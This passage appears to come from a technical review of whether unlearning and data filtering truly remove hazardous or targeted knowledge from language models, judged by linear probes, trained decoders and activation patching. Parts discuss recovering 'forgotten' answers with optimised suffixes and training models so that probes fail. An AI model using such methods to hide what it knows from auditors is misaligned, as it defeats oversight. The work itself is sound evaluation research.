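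Control tasks have a more basic problem on WMDP, because its questions don't repeat. A control task works because the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. If researchers gave each WMDP question a random letter, no probe could beat 25% on the held-out half except by luck. Selectivity would then be the probe's accuracy on the real answers minus 25 points, which adds no information to the accuracy itself. Random letters are still a useful check, since a score well above 25% would show that information had leaked between the two halves.

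Hewitt and Liang meant control tasks to complement an older check, which trains the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so whatever the probe finds must come from the prompt or the labels. This check works well for exposing topic probes whose task is easy. It is less useful for probes that look for answers, because a random network hasn't learned English. A reference model has learned enough to process the question and lacks only the hazardous facts, so it gives a much fairer baseline.

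A word-only baseline goes further by leaving out the network. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes. For example, a safe prompt may use "kill" to mean stopping a computer program. A classifier that received only short sequences of characters from the prompts reached an AUC of 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so on this set they used more than the words.

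On a second set, with prompts from other authors, the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so for one of the four models the probe was only 0.03 better. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful. A probe for hazardous biology could fail similarly by responding to technical vocabulary, which a data-filtered model also handles.

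### Probes on unlearned models

One of the first unlearned language models that researchers probed was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to forget Harry Potter. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained it on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the books. Their paper, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), reports that the model's output still showed some knowledge of the books, at about the level of Wikipedia. They released the model so that others could look for more remaining knowledge.

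In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The false answers had two versions, an easy set and a more plausible hard set. They then trained one linear probe per layer on the hidden state of the last token, in both the original model and the unlearned one.

On the easy questions, the probes were about equally accurate on the two models. On the hard questions, there was a noticeable but fairly small gap in probe accuracy between the models. On both sets of questions, both probes were more accurate than the answers the original model gave when asked directly.

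Lynch and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores. It uses labels only at the end, to decide which side means "correct". On easy questions it gave similar results for the two models, though the results varied more from layer to layer. On hard questions it barely matched the models' own answers.

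These results are good evidence that most of the knowledge survived, but much of it could also be found without probes, by asking the model in a different format. When Lynch and colleagues asked the unlearned model to choose between the two answers, it did nearly as well as the original model. Eldan and Russinovich had trained it to avoid the vocabulary of the books, and a model can answer A or B without using any of that vocabulary.

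It is also unclear how much Harry Potter knowledge the probes needed. They may have been more accurate than the original model's answers because its hidden states contained knowledge that its answers didn't show, or because the probes learned to recognise GPT-4's less plausible false answers. Plausibility should help most on the easy questions, where the two models looked alike. Probing a model that wasn't trained on the books would have shown how accurate a probe can be using plausibility alone, but the study compares only the original and unlearned models.

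The WMDP paper reports the opposite result. At every layer, Li and colleagues trained a four-way answer probe on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. They first did this with Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B after unlearning with CUT, the early form of RMU that steers hidden states towards a "novice-like" direction. In both models and both subjects, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues infer that the method does more than hide the information superficially, and that the model can no longer recall it.

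The probes are reasonable evidence against one kind of suppression, in which the middle layers still compute the answer and a later layer blocks it. As with the logit lens readings, they provide much less evidence about the weights, because the early edit deprives the later layers of usable input. Probing every layer doesn't solve this problem, because the layers before the edit have not yet computed the answer.

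Łucki and colleagues recovered the RMU model's score, so the model still holds the knowledge. If a probe on that model scored at chance, the result would be a false null.

### Multiple-choice shortcuts

A probe that scores well above chance (25%) on WMDP may not have detected any knowledge of biology. If the hidden state encodes which option is longest, a probe trained to predict the correct letter will learn to use that information, and always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions.

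O'Brien and colleagues used three models to find guessable questions, and one of them picked the correct answer 54.67% of the time when shown only the options. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results of at least one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, because its reported training data ends before WMDP was published.

Removing the questions that all three models guessed doesn't fully solve the problem. On the 868 that remain, O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model scored 35.4%. On the version that scores each answer separately, it scored 24.4%, which is chance. The two tests don't contain exactly the same questions, but the difference suggests that a model without the relevant knowledge can gain about ten points from the format. A probe's score could be inflated in the same way. Researchers can check by deleting the question, running the model on the options alone, and training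 a second probe on the resulting hidden states. The second probe's score then replaces 25% as the baseline for the first.

These shortcuts also make the near-chance probe accuracy on the CUT models more surprising. If a model lacked only the hazardous facts, its hidden states would probably still contain some of the patterns that make WMDP guessable, and a trained probe should pick them up. Accuracy barely above 25% suggests that unlearning disrupted the model's processing of the whole question, including the answer options. That fits Li and colleagues' later finding that the method worked by making the hidden states large, whatever their direction.

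Correct multiple-choice answers can also overstate how much knowledge has come back after someone reverses unlearning. In an August 2026 test on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, a researcher recovered much of the lost biology score in two models, then read small samples of the text they produced for questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of the answers in one model and 47% in the other came with reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen answer, made no sense or gave it no support. Part of this was due to general damage to the models, since the reasoning held up in only 60% to 63% of cases even for questions they had answered correctly all along.

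### Answers that models refuse to give

Refusal training offers a cleaner test of probes than unlearning does, because the knowledge is very likely still in the model. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three open chat models questions that such models often refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of a country's population. The questions covered countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman used special prompts to get the models to answer anyway, and used those answers as labels.

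The hidden states came from a different prompt, a neutral sentence that mentions the country or occupation and asks nothing. Because the answers were numbers, the probe was a regression with weights

$$\hat{w} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

Each row of $A$ is one hidden state, $y$ lists the model's answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The positive number $\lambda$ penalises large weights and ensures that the formula has a single solution when there are more weights than examples.

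The correlation between the probe's predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8 for average IQ by country. For occupations, the largest of the three models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reached about 0.7 on most questions and more than 0.9 on some. The two smaller models had lower correlations, though often still around 0.6. Hidden states from a sentence that didn't ask for an answer therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the models' answers.

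Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim that these answers are true, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. The probe predicts how the model would answer, which is the right target for studying refusal but doesn't show that the model has stored a specific fact. A model might base its IQ estimates on a rough representation of a country's wealth, and the probe might predict them from that same representation. The correlations were mostly higher when the hidden states came from the prompts that made the models answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models may be partly inventing answers in response to those prompts. WMDP's labels don't have this problem because they are correct answers that experts wrote.

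The most useful result for audits is that probes trained on one model can work on another. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions of those models. For many questions, these probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the chat models, although they often failed for political figures and invented names. Where they worked, chat training had left the representation mostly in place and had only stopped the model from stating the answer.

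Tsatsos found the same stability for harmful requests. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, but an unchanged probe's AUC on XSTest moved by no more than 0.027.

An auditor could train an answer probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the unlearned one. A score well above the options-only baseline would be strong evidence that the unlearned model still computes the answers in much the same form, since the probe would not have been trained on that model. A low score would be ambiguous, because unlearning might have destroyed the answers or only moved them to directions the probe does not measure.

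### A model at chance and a probe at 0.964

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (September 2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that much of the gap between a probe and a model's answers, often taken as a sign of hidden knowledge, can have a simpler cause. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the problems, and in the other half one small edit had made it invalid.

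Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states of a model that output YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The problems used 30 proof structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and selected layer 18 all 30 times.

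Next, they looked at the output logits. A model that can only answer YES or NO chooses according to the sign of

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO})$$

For this model, $m$ was positive on every problem but usually larger when the conclusion was valid. As a score for validity, $m$ had an AUC of 0.887. The model's answers were useless only because zero was the wrong threshold between YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.93 on other proof structures, and with it the same logits gave the right answer 81.0% of the time.

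So the output logits alone provided more than four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the logits shrank to 0.010 and 0.008. An unlearned model could score at chance for the same reason. If it outputs the same letter for nearly every WMDP question, its logits may still rank the options sensibly after subtracting each letter's average logit. This is worth checking before training a probe, because knowledge that shows up in the output logits is barely suppressed.

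When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03. It could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it matched them to the wrong letters. Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking, but a probe trained on correct labels would learn the reversed rule.

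They also checked what the probe was responding to, by removing or shuffling parts of the input:

| What the score uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.500 |
| The text, through a separate general-purpose encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Hidden states, with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Hidden states, with premises from another problem | 0.828 |
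| The model's output logits | 0.887 |
| Hidden states, full problem | 0.964 |

The 0.817 must come from the conclusion sentence itself, because the model never received the premises needed to judge whether the conclusion followed. Negated sentences were especially easy to spot. The fairest test uses invalid conclusions that swap the roles of two parties, since these keep the same words and remain grammatical. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with the correct ones. That difference shows that the model had computed something about the logic, which the headline figure alone would not have shown.

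When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions, the probe results no longer supported the claim that the models had hidden knowledge. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness on new problems at least as well as the probes did. Most of the failures were fragments, which a reader can spot without a probe.

Unlike WMDP questions, the logic problems contain everything needed to solve them. The probe therefore tests whether the model derived the answer from the prompt, while an auditor of hazardous knowledge wants to know whether the model has stored particular information. The experiment shows that a probe can be much more accurate than a model's answers, but not how often this happens with facts that a model learned in training and was later modified not to output.

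A second task gives an example of a credible null result. The model read a list of moves on a grid and had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Every false position was the true end point of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct, and a probe that received only the position scored 0.500. On paths of four to six steps, which were too long for the model to follow, the logits scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On paths of two or three steps, the logits scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The weak result on long paths is informative because the same kind of probe detected a signal in the same model when the task was easier.

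## Stronger readouts: trained text decoders and the geometry of hidden states

A linear answer probe produces one letter per question. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues instead use a generative probe, a decoder trained on hidden states to write the answer in free text. Their probes recovered material from unlearned models, including an RMU model that had done well on multiple-choice tests. It is less clear how much of that material came from the models rather than from training the probes.

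### A direction that the output step ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues begin with a theorem: a model can keep information in its hidden state while its output reveals none of it. Let $C$ be the context, meaning the question and any part of the answer already written. The model computes its last normalised hidden state $R$ from $C$, turns it into logits $W_U R + b$, and draws the next token $Z$ from the resulting probabilities. $S$ is the sensitive content of the correct answer, and $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, written as a vector of length one. The hidden state then splits into

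$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

where $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for answers with content $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything in the other directions. In the toy model with three numbers per hidden state, $v$ would pick out the third number, and $\mu_S$ would be 3, 1, −1 or −3 depending on the correct letter.

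Moving the hidden state one unit along $v$ adds the vector $W_U v$ to the logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, softmax cancels the change and the output stays the same. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far $W_U v$ is from such a uniform shift $\lambda$, taking the worst case over all tokens $i$:

$$\varepsilon = \min_\lambda \max_i \left|(W_U v)_i - \lambda\right|$$

In the toy model the third entry of every row is zero, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The theorem gives one bound for the hidden state and one for the output:

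$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\,|\,C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\zeta$, which the theorem treats as normally distributed noise. $\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread, and equals its variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. For example, if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 3, $\tau^2$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then the hidden state holds at least one bit of information about $S$, and the output bound is less than a thousandth of a bit.

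The geometric idea is sound, but these bounds fit real models poorly. The output bound is conditional on $C$. If a question has only one correct answer, $C$ already determines $S$, so $I(S;Z|C)$ is zero even for a model that always answers correctly. The proof also assumes that $\zeta$ is independent of $C$, but an ordinary model computes $R$ from $C$ without randomness. If there are only finitely many possible answers, $\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)$ is zero and so is the lower bound.

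A simpler inequality inside the proof avoids these problems. Moving the hidden state a distance $a$ along $v$ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2a^2$. This shows that an output step can hide information, but not that any unlearning method creates such a direction. RMU, for example, does not change the output step.

### Training a decoder for each layer

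The experiments test whether real unlearned models hide information in their hidden states. For each layer $\ell$, Reisizadeh and colleagues copy the model's own output matrix and train the copy, $W_\ell$, on 80% of the forget set. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\big(a_t \,|\, h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question, $a_t$ is token $t$ of the correct answer, and $h_\ell(q,a_{<t})$ is the hidden state after the question and the earlier answer tokens. The model itself stays fixed. The probe then writes answers to the remaining 20%, one token at a time.

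Before training, the generative probe gives roughly a logit lens reading. Unlike a tuned lens, it is then trained on the correct answers rather than the model's own outputs, so it can use information that those outputs don't reflect.

| Benchmark | Model | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Share of answers that imply the correct one |
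| MUSE-News | Llama-2-7B | 100 news articles and 100 questions | Word overlap with the correct text |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | The benchmark's questions without the options | Grade from 1 to 4 by a judge model |

On TOFU, they tested NPO, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. For almost all of the unlearned models, probes on intermediate layers recovered more information than appeared in the output. But unlearning had not lowered the output scores much. The original model scored 26.7% on the forget questions, and the unlearned models still scored between 15.6% and 18.6%.

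On MUSE-News, the probes recovered substantial parts of the articles from several layers. In the final layers, they also answered questions better than the models themselves did. Verbatim leakage at the output fell from 56.3 in the original model to 0.3 with NPO, 13.9 with SimNPO and 22.5 with gradient difference, although Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it as near zero for every method.

The WMDP results are the most relevant to hazardous knowledge. The judge gave almost no credit to the answers of models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, yet the probes recovered substantial content from their hidden states. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but the generative probe recovered considerably more from it than from either of them. Reisizadeh and colleagues contrast this with the near-chance accuracy of linear probes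 in the WMDP paper and conclude that linear probes can miss remaining knowledge.

They are probably right, since Łucki and colleagues had already recovered the RMU model's score by other means. The comparison itself is weaker evidence, because Reisizadeh and colleagues did not rerun the linear probes, and their own test also changed the prompt, the training labels and the scoring. The generative probe multiplies each hidden state by a single matrix, so it is no more complex than the linear probes. RMU may simply disturb the hidden states less when the prompt is a short question without four technical options. Running both probes on the same prompts would settle this.

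### What the decoder learns from its training answers

The probe is trained on answers from the forget set, so it may learn some of the forgotten material from them. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and a random split puts about 16 of them in the training set. If a training answer gives an author's genre, the probe can learn to associate the author's name with that genre and then produce the genre in a held-out answer, even if the model only carries the name forward from the prompt. Holding out whole authors would prevent this, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe only a split by question.

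WMDP's questions overlap less, but the probe can still learn the vocabulary and usual form of a correct answer from about 1,000 training answers. A judge that gives partial credit may reward answers with these features. The matrix is large enough to learn them, with about 131 million entries for Zephyr-7B.

A fair baseline would be the same probe trained on the same answers, but with hidden states from a reference model that lacks the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues include no such model in their main experiments or appendices. Their "original" model is the one before unlearning, so it indicates what a probe can recover when the knowledge is intact, but not when it is absent. Their results therefore show that a decoder trained on most of the forget set can write better answers than the unlearned model does, but not how much of the improvement comes from knowledge in the weights.

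Suitable reference models already existed for two of the three benchmarks. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses a public Llama-3.2-1B trained on TOFU without the forget set, and *Unilogit* (2025) describes a MUSE-News model trained only on the articles to be kept. The MUSE-News control would be especially informative because *MUSE* (2024) uses questions written to be unanswerable from common knowledge.

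Other experiments suggest that the missing baseline could be high. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU without 5% of the questions. This reference model still predicted 61% of the tokens in answers it had never seen when given the preceding tokens of each answer. Many of these tokens are ordinary words that grammar or the question makes likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues' entailment score is stricter, so its baseline should be lower than 61%, but probably not zero.

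Kim and colleagues also replaced the reference model's hidden state with that of a model trained on all the data, and accuracy rose to 100%. Success at the last layers is expected because little computation remains after them, but for many tokens the replacement already worked at an intermediate layer, which varied widely between inputs. A probe at one fixed layer could therefore find some answers and miss others.

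Trained readouts also find "forgotten" material in image models that never learned it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), linear probes on a classifier retrained without one class of images still recognised that class with substantial accuracy, because features learned from other classes also worked for it. *Suppression or Deletion* likewise reports high restored accuracy for retrained classifiers, and attributes it to features from pretraining. The effect should be smaller for facts, because a question usually doesn't contain its answer the way an image contains the evidence for its class.

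Another useful control is to give the decoder only the model's input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this for language models that describe another model's hidden states in words. On some tasks, the describing model did as well with the input text alone as with the hidden states.

### Measuring leakage against a reference model

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should compare an unlearned model's hidden states with those of a retrained model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) makes this comparison on TOFU, with the same type of 1-billion-parameter model and the same 400 forget questions as Reisizadeh and colleagues. Its method trains no decoder, so it can't learn the answers from labels.

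They start from the original model, which knows the answers, and record the log-probability it gives to the key words of each answer. Then they replace its hidden states at layer $\ell$ with those of the reference model and measure how far the log-probability falls, $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell$. They repeat this with hidden states from the unlearned model to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The erasure at that layer is

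$$\text{erasure}_\ell = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where clip limits the ratio to values between 0 and 1. In one example, at layer 11, the reference model's hidden states lowered the log-probability by 0.838 and the unlearned model's by 0.088. The ratio is 0.105, so the unlearned model's hidden states supported the answer almost as well as the original's. The overall score averages the layers with a drop above 0.05 for the reference model, giving more weight to larger drops.

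The original model scores about 0 and the reference model scores 1. To choose a threshold, Lee, Kim and Jo compared 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and a cutoff of 0.77 separated the two groups best. The NPO, RMU and SimNPO models with the best conventional results scored 0.619, 0.667 and 0.739, all below the cutoff. This test includes the control that the generative probe lacked. Although Reisizadeh and colleagues probed different models, both studies support the conclusion that these methods leave usable information in the hidden states on TOFU.

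A score near 1 is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish absent knowledge from an RMU-style disturbance. Hidden states scrambled by the unlearning would also lower the original model's log-probability, and clipping makes any larger drop count as complete erasure.

Lee, Kim and Jo also tried their method without the reference model, using only $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$. The ranking of 150 unlearned models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. An auditor therefore doesn't need a reference model to tell which of several methods removes more knowledge, but does need one to set the scale when judging whether the knowledge is gone.

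### Training a model against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned the generative probe into an unlearning method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It adds a term to the usual losses for forgetting and retaining:

$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\right]$$

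Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the weights of $n$ probes trained to recover the forget text from that model. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is the probes' total prediction loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second and third terms. Because of the minus sign, the objective improves when even the trained probes fail. The forget loss is NPO's. Both experiments used four probes, all in the second half of the network.

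On TOFU, PARS lowered the forget score to 13.0%, from 26.7% originally and 18.6% with NPO alone. Its score on the questions to be kept was 34.7%, slightly above the original's 30.9%. On MUSE-News, the clearest benefit appeared after brief further training on a small part of the forget set:

| Model | Article text | Article text, after further training | Questions | Questions, after further training |
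|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand such training. Compared with SAM, PARS reduced the recovered article text by about 35% and the score on questions by about 10%. The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 61% and 19% and reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but its results tables don't support these claims. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4% after further training.

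Other TOFU results suggest that some of the knowledge remains, or that unlearning went too far. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers per question, their leakage score for 64 tries was 73.7% with PARS, against 84.3% for the original model. They also tested for memorised text by looking for unusually likely tokens. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They count lower scores as better, but a model that had never read the text should not assign it such a low probability, so the PARS score looks more like active suppression than ignorance.

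A low probe score is also weaker evidence when the model was trained to produce one, as in Patil and colleagues' defence against the logit lens. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a reason, based on a very small model, Pythia-70M. Removing the direction that a memorisation probe used cut the probe's signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text, and the log-probability of the memorised tokens fell by at most 0.116. PARS changes the model's weights and uses several probes, so it may remove more of the knowledge than removing one direction does. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test it on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

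### Clustered and scattered difference vectors

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a readout that needs neither a trained decoder nor answer labels. They take questions about one subject and replace the names in each, for example turning Harry Potter into an invented person. For question $q_i$ with $K$ anonymised versions $a_i^{(k)}$, the difference vector at layer $\ell$ is

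$$\Delta v_i = h_\ell(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_\ell\big(a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

with each hidden state averaged over all tokens. The subtraction is meant to cancel grammar and wording, leaving what the model associates with the subject. Their hypothesis is that the vectors point in similar directions for a known subject and scatter for an unknown one, which they call activation fragmentation.

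To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into $B = 10$ batches, average the difference vectors in each and scale the average to length one, giving directions $\hat{d}_1,\dots,\hat{d}_{B}$. One of their main scores is the average squared distance between two of these:

$$\text{scatter} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b\neq b'}\left\|\hat{d}_b - \hat{d}_{b'}\right\|^2 = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between two directions. It is 0 when all directions agree and 2 when they are unrelated on average. In Llama-2-7B, at layer 18, the scatter was 0.800 for Harry Potter and 1.543 for TOFU's invented authors, which correspond to average cosines of 0.60 and 0.23.

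Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions on Harry Potter with 100 on TOFU's authors in ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. None of the models answered any TOFU question correctly. In all ten, the scatter was lower for Harry Potter, with an average gap of 1.203, but they had chosen the layer that maximised the gap. At layer 18, their figures for the individual models average about 0.61, and the gap for Qwen2.5-14B is only 0.035.

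The effect sizes vary even more. Cohen's $d$, the gap divided by the typical spread within each group, is 18.91 in the main results. In a later extraction with nine models and the same number of batches, it is 0.74 and not statistically significant. At a fixed depth of 80% of the layers, it is 3.01. The effect's direction is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers measure it.

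### Famous names and shared names

The two sets of questions differ in several ways besides how much the model knows about them. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, so the same few replacements recur. Replacing "Harry Potter" with the same invented name in dozens of questions should shift the hidden states in a similar direction each time. The TOFU questions are a random sample from a set about 200 authors, each with a different name and replacement, so their difference vectors would probably point in different directions even in a model that knew every author well. Peleg and colleagues also test Star Wars questions, but these too concern a single world with recurring names.

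Fame is a second confound, because the Harry Potter vectors compare a famous name with an invented one, whereas the TOFU vectors compare two invented names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal features in Gemma 2 2B that respond differently to known and unknown names. A difference vector could pick up this recognition even if the model knows none of the facts in the question. This matters for hazardous biology because a data-filtered model may well know a pathogen's name from harmless text.

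The models' accuracy gives some evidence that scatter doesn't track factual knowledge. Gemma-2B answered 4% of the Harry Potter questions correctly but had the tightest cluster of the ten models, with a scatter of 0.223, while Qwen2.5-14B had the highest accuracy, 32%, and one of the loosest clusters, at 1.116. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy and scatter is about +0.34, although the hypothesis predicts a negative one. Ten models are too few to conclude that the true relationship is positive, and differences between model families may hide a weak effect in the expected direction.

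The input also includes the correct answer after each question, so the model never has to retrieve the fact. This makes it even harder to tell whether the model knows the answer or only recognizes the names.

A cleaner test would compare two models on identical text. Peleg and colleagues call a model trained from scratch without the subject prohibitively expensive and inaccessible, and use invented authors instead. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have been public since August 2025. The TOFU models trained with and without the forget set allow a smaller version of this test. If the scatter differed between such models, famous names and repeated replacements could not explain the difference, because both models would receive the same questions.

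### Scatter and recoverability

Peleg and colleagues then asked whether scatter predicts how easily someone can recover knowledge after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models, targeting knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, and tried several ways of recovering the answers. Across 44 or 45 runs, greater scatter was associated with less recovery when the prompt included example questions (rank correlation −0.51).

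For two other recovery methods, recovery tended to be higher when the vectors were more spread out. The clearest positive correlations were with entropy measures, which are low when vectors lie along one line and high when they spread over many directions. The entropy of the difference vectors correlated at +0.48 with recovery by steering the hidden states, and the entropy of the ordinary hidden states correlated at +0.45 with recovery by an optimised suffix, a string of tokens added to the question. The average cosine between the ordinary hidden states, which falls as they spread out, correlated at −0.51 with suffix recovery.

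They suggest that examples in the prompt need one coherent direction, while steering and suffixes benefit from having many, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this. The sign change also partly reflects a change of measure, since the scatter score itself has almost no correlation with steering (0.00) or suffixes (−0.06). In a separate analysis of individual layers, the entropy of the normalised difference vectors at layer 30 correlated at −0.83 with suffix recovery, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. That figure is weak evidence too, because it comes from only 11 runs and a search over thousands of combinations.

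The recovery from example questions was also tiny. In each run of 25 test questions, the examples changed the number of correct answers by between −3 and +2. Shakespeare had the largest average gain and usually the least scatter, but its scatter was already low before unlearning. Some of the −0.51 may therefore reflect differences between the three subjects rather than how deeply the unlearning worked.

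Some of the models had not measurably unlearned anything. Peleg and colleagues count a run as successful if the overlap with the correct answers is below 0.10 and the model keeps at least 80% of its score on other material. Llama-3-8B's overlap on Harry Potter was already 0.062 before unlearning and was 0.063 after RMU, but the run still counted as a success.

The suffix results also raise doubt about whether "recovery" measures retained knowledge. The unmodified models, which had lost no knowledge, scored zero in all nine cases, while the RMU models scored between 80% and 100%. If success with a suffix depended mainly on remaining knowledge, the unmodified models should have done at least as well. A positive or negative correlation with this score is therefore poor evidence about how much knowledge a model retains.

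## Readouts on models pretrained on filtered data

Almost all the readings so far come from models that learned the target material before someone altered them. A data-filtered model should never have learned it. If a readout still scores well on one, either the filter missed something or the readout detects something the filter was not meant to remove. Very few researchers have taken readings on data-filtered models, and the most direct test used a model trained on genomes instead of text.

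### The Deep Ignorance models

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues released the language models best suited to these readouts. The public page for one of them, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists 18 models: an unfiltered baseline and 17 versions with filtered data or other safeguards. They all have 6.9 billion parameters and share one architecture and one set of training settings. The finished models trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens split evenly between web pages and selected material, such as scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. Because filtering leaves less text, the filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

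The strong filter, which uses only the keyword blocklist, removed 8.42% of documents (about 35 million) in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter also uses only the blocklist in the main phase, but it adds the text classifier in the final phase, where it removed just 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data filtered with the classifier in both phases. The most lenient of these filters removed just 0.94% of documents in the main phase.

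These are the results for the baseline and four filtered models, in per cent. The first two score columns use the two reduced versions of WMDP's biology questions, on which guessing gives 25%.

| Filter, main phase | Filter, final phase | Options shown together | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
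| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

When each answer is scored separately, all four filtered models perform at chance. Random guessing on 1,076 questions would score between about 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of cases. When the options are shown together, the models score 9 to 12 percentage points above chance, probably in large part because of the multiple-choice shortcuts described earlier. On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed as guessable, the strongly filtered model scored 49.1%.

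A filtered model might also score lower because the filter removed multiple-choice practice questions along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the difference.

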